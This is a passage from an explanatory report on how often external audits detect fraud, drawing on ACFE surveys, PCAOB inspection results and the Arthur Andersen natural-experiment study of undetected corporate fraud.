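These figures support the auditors less than they first appear to. Most of the cases are thefts, and many of the forged papers were probably meant for a supervisor rather than an auditor. Two storemen who steal together are colluding, but that doesn't help them deceive an auditor who counts the stock. The median fraud also lasted 12 months whether it had one perpetrator, two, or more. If collusion made frauds much harder to discover by any means, those with accomplices would probably last longer. Accomplices may also make a fraud easier to discover,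 because each is another person who might talk or be overheard. That would help whoever receives the tips, who is seldom the external auditor.

### The chance that a sample includes a fake

An auditor may never examine a false document, even if the forgeries are crude. Suppose Marden received 100,000 supplier invoices last year, of which 50 are fake, and its auditor chooses 60 at random. Each chosen invoice has a 99.95% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.9995^60, or about 97%. The sample has only about a 3% chance of including a fake.

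The auditor also has to recognise the fake. If he or she spots one forgery in five, which is an assumed rate rather than a measured one, the chance of discovering the fraud falls to about 0.6%, or one audit in 170.

A larger sample is of limited help. Marden's auditor would need to examine about 1,400 invoices for a 50% chance of including a fake, and about 6,900 for a 50% chance of recognising one. The second figure assumes the auditor has an independent chance of recognising each forgery. If one person made all 50 in the same way, an auditor who accepted the first would probably accept the rest, however large the sample.

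The example is unfair to auditors, however, because they look for fraud among items that seem risky rather than relying on random samples. Suppose Marden's auditor uses software to pick out 2,000 invoices from suppliers that are new, have no telephone number or always bill just below the limit for a second signature. If 40 of the 50 fakes are in that group, a random 60 from the group will include at least one fake about 70% of the time. The auditor's chance of recognising one is about 21%, roughly 35 times the chance with the purely random sample.

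It is also unfair because the fraud may be too small to matter. If Marden's invoices average $5,000 and the fakes are of ordinary size, they add up to $250,000, a sixteenth of materiality. An auditor who misses them has broken no promise. For 50 fakes to reach $4 million, they would have to average $80,000 each. Auditors often select items in proportion to their value, so an $80,000 invoice is 16 times as likely to be chosen as a $5,000 one. With that method, 60 selections from $500 million of invoices would include a fake in about 38% of audits, and the auditor would recognise one in about 9% of all audits.

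Auditors also run tests other than sampling invoices, so a fraud that escapes the sample may still show up in a stock count or an unexplained change in costs. But a fraudster who knows how auditors choose invoices can make the fakes look ordinary by using an established supplier's name, keeping the amounts modest and spreading them over the year. The 70% figure depends on 40 fakes falling into the risky group, and a careful fraudster would try to keep them all out of it.

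### What the public expects, and the reply to the profession

Many people expect an auditor to find fraud, or at least any fraud large enough to ruin a company. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between this belief and what auditors undertake to do. If Marden collapsed after its managers invented $30 million of sales, an investor who relied on the clean opinion would ask what the audit was for. The auditor would answer that the evidence looked persuasive and that reasonable assurance is not a guarantee.

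The IAASB says that recent corporate failures and fraud cases have shaken public confidence and led investors and regulators to call for stronger standards. It began the revision in 2020 with a discussion paper on how public perceptions of auditors differ from their actual responsibilities. The board heard little at first from people who use financial statements and had to seek them out later, so its account of public opinion draws heavily on regulators and the profession itself.

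Better explanations may not close the gap. The board's draft would have required auditors with no significant fraud matters to report to say so. Some respondents objected that readers would take this to mean more than reasonable assurance, which would widen the gap. Readers could easily mistake a statement that the auditor had nothing to report about fraud for a statement that there was no fraud.

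But the standards already require auditors to look for material fraud, so the gap isn't only a misunderstanding. The staff of the SEC's chief accountant made this argument in 2022, in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*. They had heard that auditors often begin discussions of fraud by listing what they are not required to do. They called this "deeply concerning", because an auditor who starts from the limits of the job may be less sceptical and so less likely to detect fraud.

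The SEC's staff also pointed out that the duty comes from US securities law as well as auditing standards. The law requires every audit of a listed company to include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that directly and materially affect the accounts. The staff cited a 2017 federal case, *Colonial BancGroup v. PricewaterhouseCoopers*, as precedent that auditors must design their audits to detect material fraud. The staff's statement has no legal force, but the law and standards it describes do.

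The staff's practical advice answers some of the profession's points about concealment. Auditors who identify a fraud risk should choose a test that suits it, rather than simply take a larger sample, and should consider bringing in a forensic specialist. They should be wary of large invoices with vague descriptions, and of new evidence that managers produce late in the audit to settle an awkward question. The staff think even "trust but verify" can be a bias if the auditor starts by believing that managers are honest. At Calder, this advice might lead the team to visit Northgate instead of examining another 60 invoices. The staff also cited deadlines, fee pressure and the wish to keep clients satisfied as reasons why auditors may not follow this advice, and PCAOB inspectors regularly find that they haven't.

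The international board, IAASB, took a similar position when it revised ISA 240. Some respondents asked it to state that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud. It refused because detecting material misstatements due to fraud is part of the auditor's overall objective, and it noted that few respondents shared the view. So auditors can defend missing the $104,000 theft at Marden by saying that finding fraud is not their job, but neither board accepts that defence for the $30 million of invented sales.

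The argument that materiality explains the low detection share is therefore strongest for ACFE's survey, where most of the frauds are thefts that would barely register in a large company's accounts. It does much less to explain the auditors' 7.4% in the lawsuits that Dyck and colleagues studied, because those lawsuits were against large companies accused of misleading their investors. For frauds like these, the profession has to argue instead that they were concealed. That may be a good explanation in some cases and an excuse in others. An auditor who accepts a flawless forgery and one who overlooks a duplicated serial number sign the same clean opinion, so only someone who goes back through the audit files can tell which of them did the work properly.

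## The regulators' view: many audits rest on too little evidence

Each year, PCAOB inspectors review a selection of finished audits, and in many of them they conclude that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. In 2022 and 2023 they reached that conclusion about a quarter of the audits they inspected at the four largest firms. On this view, auditors miss some frauds because they skip required work, whether or not the fraud was well hidden.

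The inspectors' findings leave little doubt that auditors skip required work, but the number of frauds they miss as a result is much harder to estimate. Findings fell sharply in 2025, and a former PCAOB lawyer suspects this is partly because the regulator has been weakened.

### How an inspection works

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and otherwise at least once every three years, with a few exceptions. It currently inspects six firms annually: the Big Four, which are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and the smaller BDO and Grant Thornton.

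In 2025 PCAOB inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four, mostly of accounts for 2024. According to *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), they chose 48 of KPMG's 64 based on risk, usually because they thought the accounts were more likely than most to contain a material misstatement. They picked 12 at random so that the firm could not predict the choice. A separate "target team" chose the other four to study current topics, such as audit work that firms send to offshore service centres. The split was the same at the other three firms.

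Inspectors read only part of each audit, generally the most complex or risky areas. They work from the auditor's own papers and the company's public filings, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books. The firm then receives a draft report and has 30 days to send objections to the board, which can change the draft. After the board approves the final version, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC to review it.

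Part I.A of the published report contains the most serious findings, where, in the PCAOB's view, the firm lacked sufficient evidence when it signed its opinion on the accounts, the company's controls, or both. Part I.B covers other breaches, such as failing to give the audit committee a required document, and Part I.C covers independence. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control system, which the PCAOB publishes only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months.

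### What auditors left undone

The PCAOB does not name the companies in its reports. In the KPMG report, "Issuer B" is a financial company that KPMG was auditing for the first time. The company held assets for its customers and managed them with a service provider's software. Moving the assets required passwords stored on several mobile devices, and the company had locked away recovery information in case the devices became unusable. The description fits cryptocurrency, though the PCAOB doesn't say what the assets were. KPMG had identified a fraud risk in this area.

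To test whether the company controlled the assets, KPMG looked at transactions that the company started and approved with the devices. This is a sensible test, since a company that can move an asset presumably has access to it. But the accounts describe the company's position at the end of the year, and it made these transactions later. KPMG did nothing to check that the company had the devices and passwords at the end of the year, or that its procedures had not changed in between. If an employee had taken a device in December and returned it before the test, KPMG would have got the same result.

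The inspectors also found that KPMG tested no control against the loss or misuse of the devices. KPMG did test the company's review of who could access the recovery information, but it did not examine how the reviewers decided whether each person's access was reasonable.

The PCAOB does not suggest that anyone stole these assets. Still, a thief would have needed much less skill than Calder's finance director, who had to recruit the owner of Northgate Supply to deceive Calder's auditors. KPMG had too little evidence about the date that mattered, so a thief would not have needed to forge any.

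*2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (PCAOB, 2026) describes a case that concealment explains even less well. PwC tested a financial company's revenue partly by checking customers' payments under a selection of amended contracts. Every payment in the selection had arrived before the amendment took effect, and PwC did not evaluate whether the customers were paying for services under the amended contracts. There may be an innocent explanation, such as payment in advance, but the mismatch was visible in PwC's own sample.

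Skipping one test can also weaken the tests an auditor does carry out. Calder's auditors examined 25 payments to see whether a control worked, and could then check fewer payments themselves. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes an audit in which Deloitte tested no controls over the prices a company used to record some of its revenue, yet chose a sample size that assumed those controls were reliable. The inspectors concluded that the sample was too small.

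### How often inspectors find deficiencies

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, collected the results that the PCAOB published for the six firms on August 13, 2026. Each percentage is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
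| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% | 20 of 256 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |

The Big Four's combined rate was also 26% in 2022. Their clients make up about 80% of the value of US listed companies, so investors in large companies are more likely to rely on an audit from the upper part of the table.

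The results are worse for audits of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. In 2025 the PCAOB reviewed 103 of these audits by 61 accounting firms, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits, down from more than 75% in 2024. That percentage may include less serious faults than the Part I.A rate does.

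Audit regulators outside the United States pool their results in a yearly survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), which covers the global networks of the same six firms. Regulators in 52 jurisdictions contributed to the 2025 survey. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reported a rise in inspection findings, although they have generally fallen over a longer period. The steep American fall was therefore probably not part of a worldwide one, but the comparison is rough because regulators choose and judge audits in different ways.

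### How many findings concern fraud procedures

For every Part I.A deficiency, the PCAOB cites the standards the firm broke. Few of the citations in its reports on the Big Four and BDO concern AS 2401, the fraud standard.

| Part I.A citations at the Big Four and BDO | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All standards | 388 | 278 | 74 |
| *AS 2401*, on fraud | 7 | 2 | 0 |

BDO received six of the seven fraud citations in 2023. In 2025 the largest group of citations, 32 of 74, involved the standard on auditing a company's controls.

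Inspectors also put a few fraud-related breaches in the less serious Part I.B. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C* (2026) reports one audit in which BDO did not properly consider the characteristics of fraudulent journal entries when choosing which entries to test. In four audits, BDO did not ask managers, internal auditors or the audit committee all the required questions about fraud risks. In one audit, Deloitte did not ask the audit committee about fraud risks. In total, inspectors listed six such breaches across the 285 audits they reviewed at the five firms.

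These counts miss some weaknesses that matter for fraud, because an auditor can break a general rule on evidence in the area where fraud is most likely. In 5 of the 30 audits with Part I.A deficiencies at these firms, the weakness was in an area where the auditor had identified a fraud risk. One was KPMG's audit of the client with the passwords. In another, Deloitte tested revenue using the company's own report on customer discounts, without checking that the report was accurate. A manager could have inflated revenue by leaving discounts out of that report. BDO had two such cases, and the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) describes one in which EY did not examine how a company's reviewers judged the budgets behind its sales incentives.

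Journal-entry testing seems to be a bigger problem outside the largest firms' American audits. The PCAOB's staff wrote in *Audit Focus Journal Entries* that they continued to find "a large number of deficiencies" in this testing. Journal entries were also among the three areas with the most deficiencies in the 2025 broker-dealer inspections.

The clearest example of auditors not looking is a July 2026 disciplinary case against BDO's Brazilian firm. According to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Brazilian Audit Firm for Audit Failures and Quality Control Violations* (2026), the PCAOB found that the firm never carried out the tests it had planned on manual journal entries with a heightened risk of fraud in a telecommunications company's 2020 accounts. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

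### What a deficiency rate can tell us about fraud

A deficient audit can still end in a correct opinion. The Center for Audit Quality, the American audit firms' association, points out that only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, a correction of the company's published accounts. The client, a health care company audited by BDO, planned to sell some businesses and had recorded a loss on them that was larger than their book value. The PCAOB does not call this fraud.

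But the association's figure is a minimum. Inspectors cannot see the company's books, and the PCAOB says it often cannot tell whether the accounts were wrong. If a director had invented sales and the auditor had tested revenue badly, the inspectors could criticise the testing without learning that the sales were false. One PwC client whose audit was inspected restated its accounts after reconsidering how it had classified some debt, but the association did not count it because the restatement was independent of the inspection.

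The headline rate probably overstates how common deficiencies are among all Big Four audits, because inspectors look mainly where they expect trouble. In 2025, they found deficiencies in 19 of the 192 Big Four audits they chose for risk (10%) and in 1 of the 64 they chose at random or through the target team (2%). The equivalent figures for 2024 were 23% and 8%. A single deficient audit is too little to base an estimate on, but the lower rate is likely to be closer to the truth for an ordinary audit. The headline rate also leaves out some deficiencies, because inspectors read only part of each file and the PCAOB does not try to find every deficiency.

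An auditor can also pass inspection after missing a fraud. If inspectors picked Calder's audit and read the papers on Northgate, they would find a signed order, a delivery note and a letter in which Northgate confirmed the $4 million debt. The file might be excellent even though the sale was a sham. Inspectors check whether the auditor collected enough evidence of the right kind, but they cannot question Northgate's owner or search his desk for the side letter.

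The deficiency rates allow a rough estimate of how much skipped work could matter. Suppose 26% of all audits are deficient and a deficient audit never uncovers fraud, which is surely too harsh. If every firm then did the required work, auditors would find about 1.35 (1/0.74) times as many frauds. Their share of detections would rise from 2% to just under 3% in ACFE's 2026 survey, and from 7.4% to about 10% in the lawsuits that Dyck and colleagues studied. Even with the broker-dealer deficiency rate of 66%, auditors would find only about three times as many. The true effect could be larger if deficient audits are concentrated at companies that commit fraud, or if inspectors overlook many deficiencies. But on these figures, skipped work is unlikely to be the main reason external auditors uncover far fewer frauds than tips do.

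### Why the Big Four's rate fell to 8%

The firms say their audits got better. EY told Ho and Flook that its 5% rate was its best ever and a "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and people. An EY executive told CFO Dive that the firm had considered its earlier rate unacceptable and focused on improving it. Deloitte credits its staff's judgement, helped by AI tools. These explanations are plausible, but the statements don't show which change removed which kind of deficiency.

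George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, doubts that this is the whole story. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, he raises the possibility that the regulator has become more lenient with the largest firms. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has since replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Kramer quotes a law firm's advice that "there has never been a better time" for audit firms to challenge inspection findings.

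Kramer calculates a 1 in 6,000 chance that random variation would produce EY's improvement, and a 1 in 14,000 chance for the Big Four combined. He had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, do the calculations and then checked them himself. Across the four firms, inspectors found 50 deficient audits out of 255 in 2024 and 20 out of 256 in 2025. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, one would expect about 35 each year, and a split as uneven as 50 and 20 would hardly ever happen by chance.

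This rules out luck fairly convincingly, but more lenient inspections would produce the same numbers as better audits. The calculation also assumes the inspected audits were chosen at random, but inspectors chose three-quarters of them for risk. They could have chosen easier audits in 2025, though the reports show no obvious sign of that. The split between risk-based, random and target-team choices barely changed. Inspectors looked at revenue slightly more often than before (185 times, up from 179) and found revenue deficiencies in 8 audits, down from 20.

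Kramer extends the earlier trend to argue that the fall was too steep to be credible. The trend from 2022 would have given a rate of 17% in 2025, and the trend from 2023 would have given 14%. The difference between 14% and the actual 8% is about 16 audits across the four firms. But two or three points are a weak basis for a forecast, and these rates have changed sharply before. PwC's rate was 30% in 2019, and in 2020 inspectors faulted only one of its 52 audits, according to Compliance Week. The four firms' rates averaged about 12% that year. Accounting Today's *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections* reports a rise at EY, from 12 of 56 audits in 2021 to 25 of 54 in 2022. So a sudden improvement has precedent, and it may not last.

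In 2025 the PCAOB dated all four firms' reports February 26 and published them in March. In 2026 it dated the Deloitte and KPMG reports May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22, and published them all in August. Two new board members took office in February 2026, but Kramer thinks their inexperience can't explain why the board approved two reports in May and the last one only in July. He suspects that PwC or EY, or both, persuaded the board to drop findings from a draft.

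He thinks it less likely that a firm went to the SEC. During an SEC review, the PCAOB must normally publish the undisputed part of the report, and no partial versions appeared. However, the PCAOB (2026) has updated a different inspection report after an SEC decision.

In the PwC report, the PCAOB blacked out PwC's response to the draft, which is consistent with Kramer's suspicion. The PCAOB says it routinely does this, on request, for passages about points it later omitted or corrected. But a correction may have been deserved, and we can't tell from one redacted letter how many findings changed, if any did.

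The timing suggests that the new board did not produce most of the fall. In September 2025, George Botic, then the acting chair, said that early results for the year showed fewer Part I.A deficiencies at the six firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). A week later, EY forecast a rate below 10%, Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reported. That meant at most six deficient audits out of 64, down from 18 the year before. If EY based its forecast on what inspectors had already told it, then at least 12 of the eventual 15-audit drop came before the new members arrived.

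That leaves the possibility that inspectors became more cautious during 2025, when Congress and the SEC were already threatening their agency. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, from 31 deficient audits out of 57 to 19 out of 56. This fits general leniency or general improvement better than favouritism towards the Big Four alone, although the Big Four's deficiency rate fell more steeply. *Deloitte Canada and De Visser Gray LLP receive excellent reviews* (Ellis, 2026) also connects good results in Canada with a weaker regulator, calling the PCAOB "defanged", but PCAOB inspectors had reviewed only five of Deloitte Canada's audits.

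Kramer concedes that his account means "piling one speculation on top of another", because the law keeps the process secret. But he finds it even more speculative to credit the whole fall to huge improvements at four firms at once. The most direct evidence would be the draft reports. The PCAOB allows audit firms to discuss unpublished findings with their clients' audit committees, so Kramer suggests that the committees ask what changed between the draft and final versions, and why. Congress could ask how each board member voted and whether former EY staff took part in decisions about EY, where the PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work.

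If the drafts and the final reports listed the same audits, the suspicion that the board or the SEC removed findings would be wrong, but inspectors might still have written fewer findings in the first place. To test that, independent reviewers would have to re-examine some of the 2025 files without knowing what the inspectors had decided. The PCAOB could also explain the improvement. It published a staff study alongside the 2024 results, but Kramer has seen nothing similar for 2025.

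Next year's results may not show whether the 8% was real, even if the 2026 rate is low, because the PCAOB is changing its inspections and may choose or judge audits differently. Its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans in June 2026 to revamp the inspection programme, and the board is forming an Inspections Modernization Council, Accounting Today reports. EY had asked for modernisation in May, in its *PCAOB No. 2026-001, Request for Public Comment PCAOB Strategic Priorities* (2026). The PCAOB has also postponed a new standard on firms' quality control by a year, to December 15, 2026, according to its *All Inspections Updates*, and in June the PCAOB (2026) asked for comments on amending the standard. Logothetis also wants a permanent inspection programme for broker-dealer auditors by early 2027, so not every change points towards leniency.

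## How likely an audit is to find a fraud

The 2% in ACFE's 2026 survey is the share of detected frauds that auditors found. Someone who relies on a clean opinion would want a different figure, the chance that an audit finds a fraud when there is one. The share also depends on how quickly other people find frauds. If auditors recognised every fraud they met, but tips exposed 98 of every 100 frauds before an auditor arrived, the auditors' share would be 2% and their chance of finding a fraud would be 100%. If only auditors ever found frauds, and they found one in a thousand, their share would be 100% and their chance 0.1%.

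To estimate an audit's chance of finding a fraud from the share of known frauds that audits uncovered, we need to know how many victims had an auditor, how quickly other methods find frauds, how many frauds could show up in an audit at all, and how many are never found. ACFE's data help with the first three. A study of what came to light after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed helps with the last.

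### From a share to a chance per audit

The calculations below combine ACFE's figures with assumptions that nobody has measured. They illustrate what the low share would mean if those assumptions held.

The 2% figure is fairly well supported. The average of ACFE's eight regional figures, weighted by the number of cases, is 2.2%, though the regions range from 0% in Asia-Pacific and Latin America to 4% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* (2026), an accounting firm's summary of the survey, puts internal and external audit together at 17%. Internal audit alone accounts for 15%, which leaves 2% for external audit. But the 2024 survey gave 3%, as does the 2026 table of losses after adjustment, so each calculation is worth redoing with 3%.

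The share also depends on how the survey asks its question. In the 2006 edition, external audits detected 12% of the frauds, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Some of those cases had more than one "initial" detection method, so the percentages add up to 114%. If they were scaled down to total 100%, external audit's share would still be about 10.5%, so double counting explains little of the gap between 2006 and 2026. The 2006 cases were also all American, and 25% of them were discovered by accident, compared with 4% now, so respondents may have understood the categories differently.

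Counting only the 83% of victims that had external audits raises the share of frauds found by external auditors from 2% to 2.4%, or from 3% to 3.6%. The increase is larger for small organisations, because only 51% of victims with fewer than 100 employees had an external audit. If auditors also found 2% of the frauds at these small organisations, they would have found about 4% of the frauds at the audited ones.

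Because audits are yearly, some frauds end before an auditor can look for them. To see how much this matters, assume that methods other than audits expose half of the hidden frauds each year, and that frauds begin at random times between audits. The first assumption fits ACFE's survey data reasonably well. It implies that 50% of frauds end within one year, 75% within two and 88% within three, compared with 56%, 78% and 87% in the survey.

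Half of the frauds that begin the day after an audit stay hidden for the year until the next one, while almost all of those that begin the day before an audit are still hidden when it takes place. Averaged over all start dates in the year, 72% of frauds are still hidden at their first audit. If each audit has a 1.7% chance of finding a fraud that is still hidden, auditors find about 24 of every 1,000 frauds at audited companies, which is the 2.4% share.

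| Audit | Frauds still hidden | Frauds the audit finds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 721 | 12 |
| Second | 354 | 6 |
| Third | 174 | 3 |
| All later audits | 86 at the fourth, then about half as many each year | 3 |

So competition from other methods does not explain why audits uncover such a small share of frauds. Other methods expose 28% of frauds before the first audit, but the rest often go through a second or third audit, and the average fraud goes through about 1.4. The chance that a single audit uncovers a fraud is therefore lower than the share of frauds that audits uncover. If the survey put that share at 3%, the chance per audit would be 2.6%. Even if other methods exposed nine in ten hidden frauds every year, which is implausible, a 2.4% share would imply a chance of only about 6% per audit.

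The calculation so far includes many frauds that an audit could not be expected to find. The bribe to Calder's buyer never entered Calder's books, and the clerk's $20,000 theft was too small for the audit's tests to look for. Suppose only a tenth of frauds are large enough, and visible enough in the accounts, for an audit to have a real chance of finding them, and that every fraud the auditors found belonged to that tenth. Then the auditors found 24 of 100 eligible frauds instead of 24 of 1,000, and the chance of discovery per audit rises from 1.7% to about 20%.

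| Proportion of frauds that are eligible | Chance per audit if the survey figure is 2% | Chance per audit if it is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| A fifth | 9% | 14% |
| A tenth | 20% | 33% |
| A twentieth | 50% | 100% |

The answer depends almost entirely on the proportion of frauds assumed to be eligible. The figure in the bottom right-hand cell is not credible, because auditors would have to catch every eligible fraud at the first opportunity, so at least some of the frauds they find must come from a wider group. A tenth is a reasonable guess for the proportion. Financial statement fraud made up 6% of ACFE's cases, and 20% of all cases involved losses of $1 million or more, although a loss of that size would be immaterial at a very large company.

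Even so, 20% is probably too high. Half of the frauds that external auditors found cost $334,000 or less, and some of those must have been immaterial to the organisations. If only half of the auditors' discoveries fell within the eligible tenth, the chance of finding an eligible fraud would be 9%. Eligible frauds also last longer than others, so they go through more audits. The median financial statement fraud in ACFE's survey lasted 24 months, twice as long as the typical fraud. If other methods expose half of the eligible frauds every two years, a 24% share implies a chance of about 10% per audit, or 18% with the higher survey figure.

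### Arthur Andersen's clients as a natural experiment

All of these calculations leave out the frauds that nobody found.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the forced switch of Arthur Andersen's clients to new auditors as a natural experiment. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms, and it audited Enron and about a fifth of large American listed companies. After Enron's accounting fraud came to light in late 2001, investors began to suspect Andersen's other clients. The Department of Justice indicted the firm, a court convicted it of obstructing justice (the verdict was later overturned on appeal), and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had a strong motive to find whatever Andersen had missed, and journalists and short sellers were looking for similar frauds. If frauds came to light much more often at former Andersen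 clients than at other companies, the difference would give an idea of how many stay hidden in normal times.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other American companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and surfaced between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen the extra scrutiny when those frauds started, so it can't have deterred them.

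The estimate comes from a basic rule of conditional probability:

P(fraud and caught) = P(caught | fraud) × P(fraud)

P(fraud) is the proportion of companies that commit fraud. P(caught | fraud), the detection likelihood, is the proportion of those companies that somebody catches. We can observe only the left-hand side, the proportion of companies that commit fraud and get caught. If that is 2%, perhaps 2% of companies commit fraud and all of them get caught, or perhaps 20% do and one in ten gets caught.

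A second group of companies helps to separate the two. Write the equation once for former Andersen clients (A) and once for other companies (O), then divide:

P(fraud and caught, in O) ÷ P(fraud and caught, in A) = [P(caught | fraud, in O) ÷ P(caught | fraud, in A)] × [P(fraud, in O) ÷ P(fraud, in A)]

Two assumptions simplify the right-hand side. One is that former Andersen clients were as likely as other companies to have committed fraud, which makes the last bracket equal to 1. The other is that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, which makes P(caught | fraud, in A) equal to 1. That leaves:

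P(caught | fraud, in O) = P(fraud and caught, in O) ÷ P(fraud and caught, in A)

The likelihood of detecting a fraud in normal times is then the rate of exposed fraud at ordinary companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients, and both rates are observable.

### One fraud in three

Dyck and colleagues applied the formula to four measures of misconduct. The first, auditor-detected fraud, covers shareholder lawsuits over frauds that an auditor exposed directly, or that the company or an analyst revealed after the auditor issued a qualified opinion (one that states a reservation about the accounts). The second counts restatements, excluding clerical errors. The third, securities fraud, covers all shareholder lawsuits, including some unrelated to accounting. The fourth is SEC enforcement releases, the regulator's public notices about accounting and auditing misconduct. The study gives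 the totals and the ratios, from which readers can calculate the number of cases in each group.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients (of 353) | Other companies (of 2,404) | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor-detected fraud | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

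On every measure, more misconduct came to light at former Andersen clients. The gap is least certain for the SEC's releases, where chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

The researchers trust the top two rows most because the new auditors were well placed to find errors in the accounts, but not some of the conduct behind the securities lawsuits. Sotheby's shareholders, for instance, sued because the auction house hadn't told them that its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's, which broke no accounting rule. Pooling the top two measures gives the study's best estimate, a detection likelihood of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two frauds in three go undetected.

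To estimate how common fraud is, the researchers divided the rate of exposed fraud by the likelihood of detection. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that was later exposed. Dividing by 0.33 gives 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. But 0.33 is the detection likelihood for a different kind of misconduct. The likelihood for securities fraud is 0.47, which would give 7%. The researchers prefer 10% because they think 0.47 is too high, for the reason the Sotheby's case illustrates. That argument is fair, but the 10% depends on it as well as on the data.

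The same division gives 41% for restatements, which would mean that about two in five large companies were misreporting something beyond a clerical error in any one year. The researchers say they don't want to call all of this misreporting severe.

### How far to trust the estimate

The formula assumes that Andersen's clients committed no more fraud than other companies. If they committed more, more would have come out even under normal scrutiny, and the formula would exaggerate the amount of hidden fraud. If they were one and a half times as fraudulent, the true detection likelihood would be about 0.5. The researchers compared the two groups in 1998 to 2000 and found no statistically reliable difference. Auditors, for example, had exposed fraud at 1.9% of Andersen's clients and 2.0% of other companies. That comparison isn't enough on its own, because if Andersen was a lax auditor, its clients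 could have committed more fraud without getting caught more often. Two statistical scores that predict manipulation from a company's accounts avoid this problem, and they showed no more signs of manipulation among Andersen's clients either.

The mix of industries is more worrying. Andersen had more clients than its rivals in utilities, communications and transport. The researchers repeated the analysis while leaving out one industry at a time and concluded that the estimates barely moved. The estimate for restatements did stay between 0.31 and 0.37, but the estimate for auditor-detected fraud doubled from 0.29 to 0.59 without communications and transport. Andersen's former clients had only seven such fraud cases, so a few companies can change the estimate that much.

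This makes the restatements important, and they account for 168 of the 189 cases behind the best estimate. Restatements aren't necessarily fraud, a point made in the study. A new auditor who inherits a client under suspicion may insist on correcting judgements that another firm would have accepted, and each correction would look as if it had exposed something hidden.

The lawsuits in this study, like those in the researchers' earlier one, show only alleged fraud. If lawyers were more willing to sue a company because Andersen had audited it, and the company was more willing to settle, the study would count frauds that never existed.

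The extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients almost certainly missed some frauds, and this error makes the estimated detection likelihood too high rather than too low. If the scrutiny exposed only 70% of the frauds at those companies, the detection likelihood elsewhere would be 0.23 rather than 0.33. About a quarter of Andersen's clients followed their audit partner to a new firm, which may have made the second look less rigorous. Enron also made everyone more careful about companies that Andersen had never audited, which narrows the gap between the two groups and hides some of the undetected fraud. For these reasons, Dyck and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the amount of fraud. That holds only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies and the extra allegations were sound.

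The extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients may only have exposed frauds that would have come out a few years later anyway. If so, the study would have measured how quickly frauds come out, not how many stay hidden. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the attention had faded. Restatements and SEC releases were about equally common in both groups. For securities fraud the ratio was 0.63, which they treat as no difference because 53 cases are too few to distinguish it from 1. But it isn't far from the original 0.47, so part of the gap in securities lawsuits may reflect a lasting difference between the two groups of companies.

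Two further comparisons support the general result. Among 7,553 smaller companies, the estimates were 0.42 for restatements and 0.29 for securities fraud, both clearly below 1. Other researchers had found that the Big Four issued going-concern warnings, which say that a company may not survive, to 5.6% of large former Andersen clients and 2.3% of similar companies, a ratio of 0.41. The evidence suggests that at least half of the misconduct at large companies around 2001 probably stayed hidden, but the exact figure of one in three is much less certain.

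### Other estimates, and the years since

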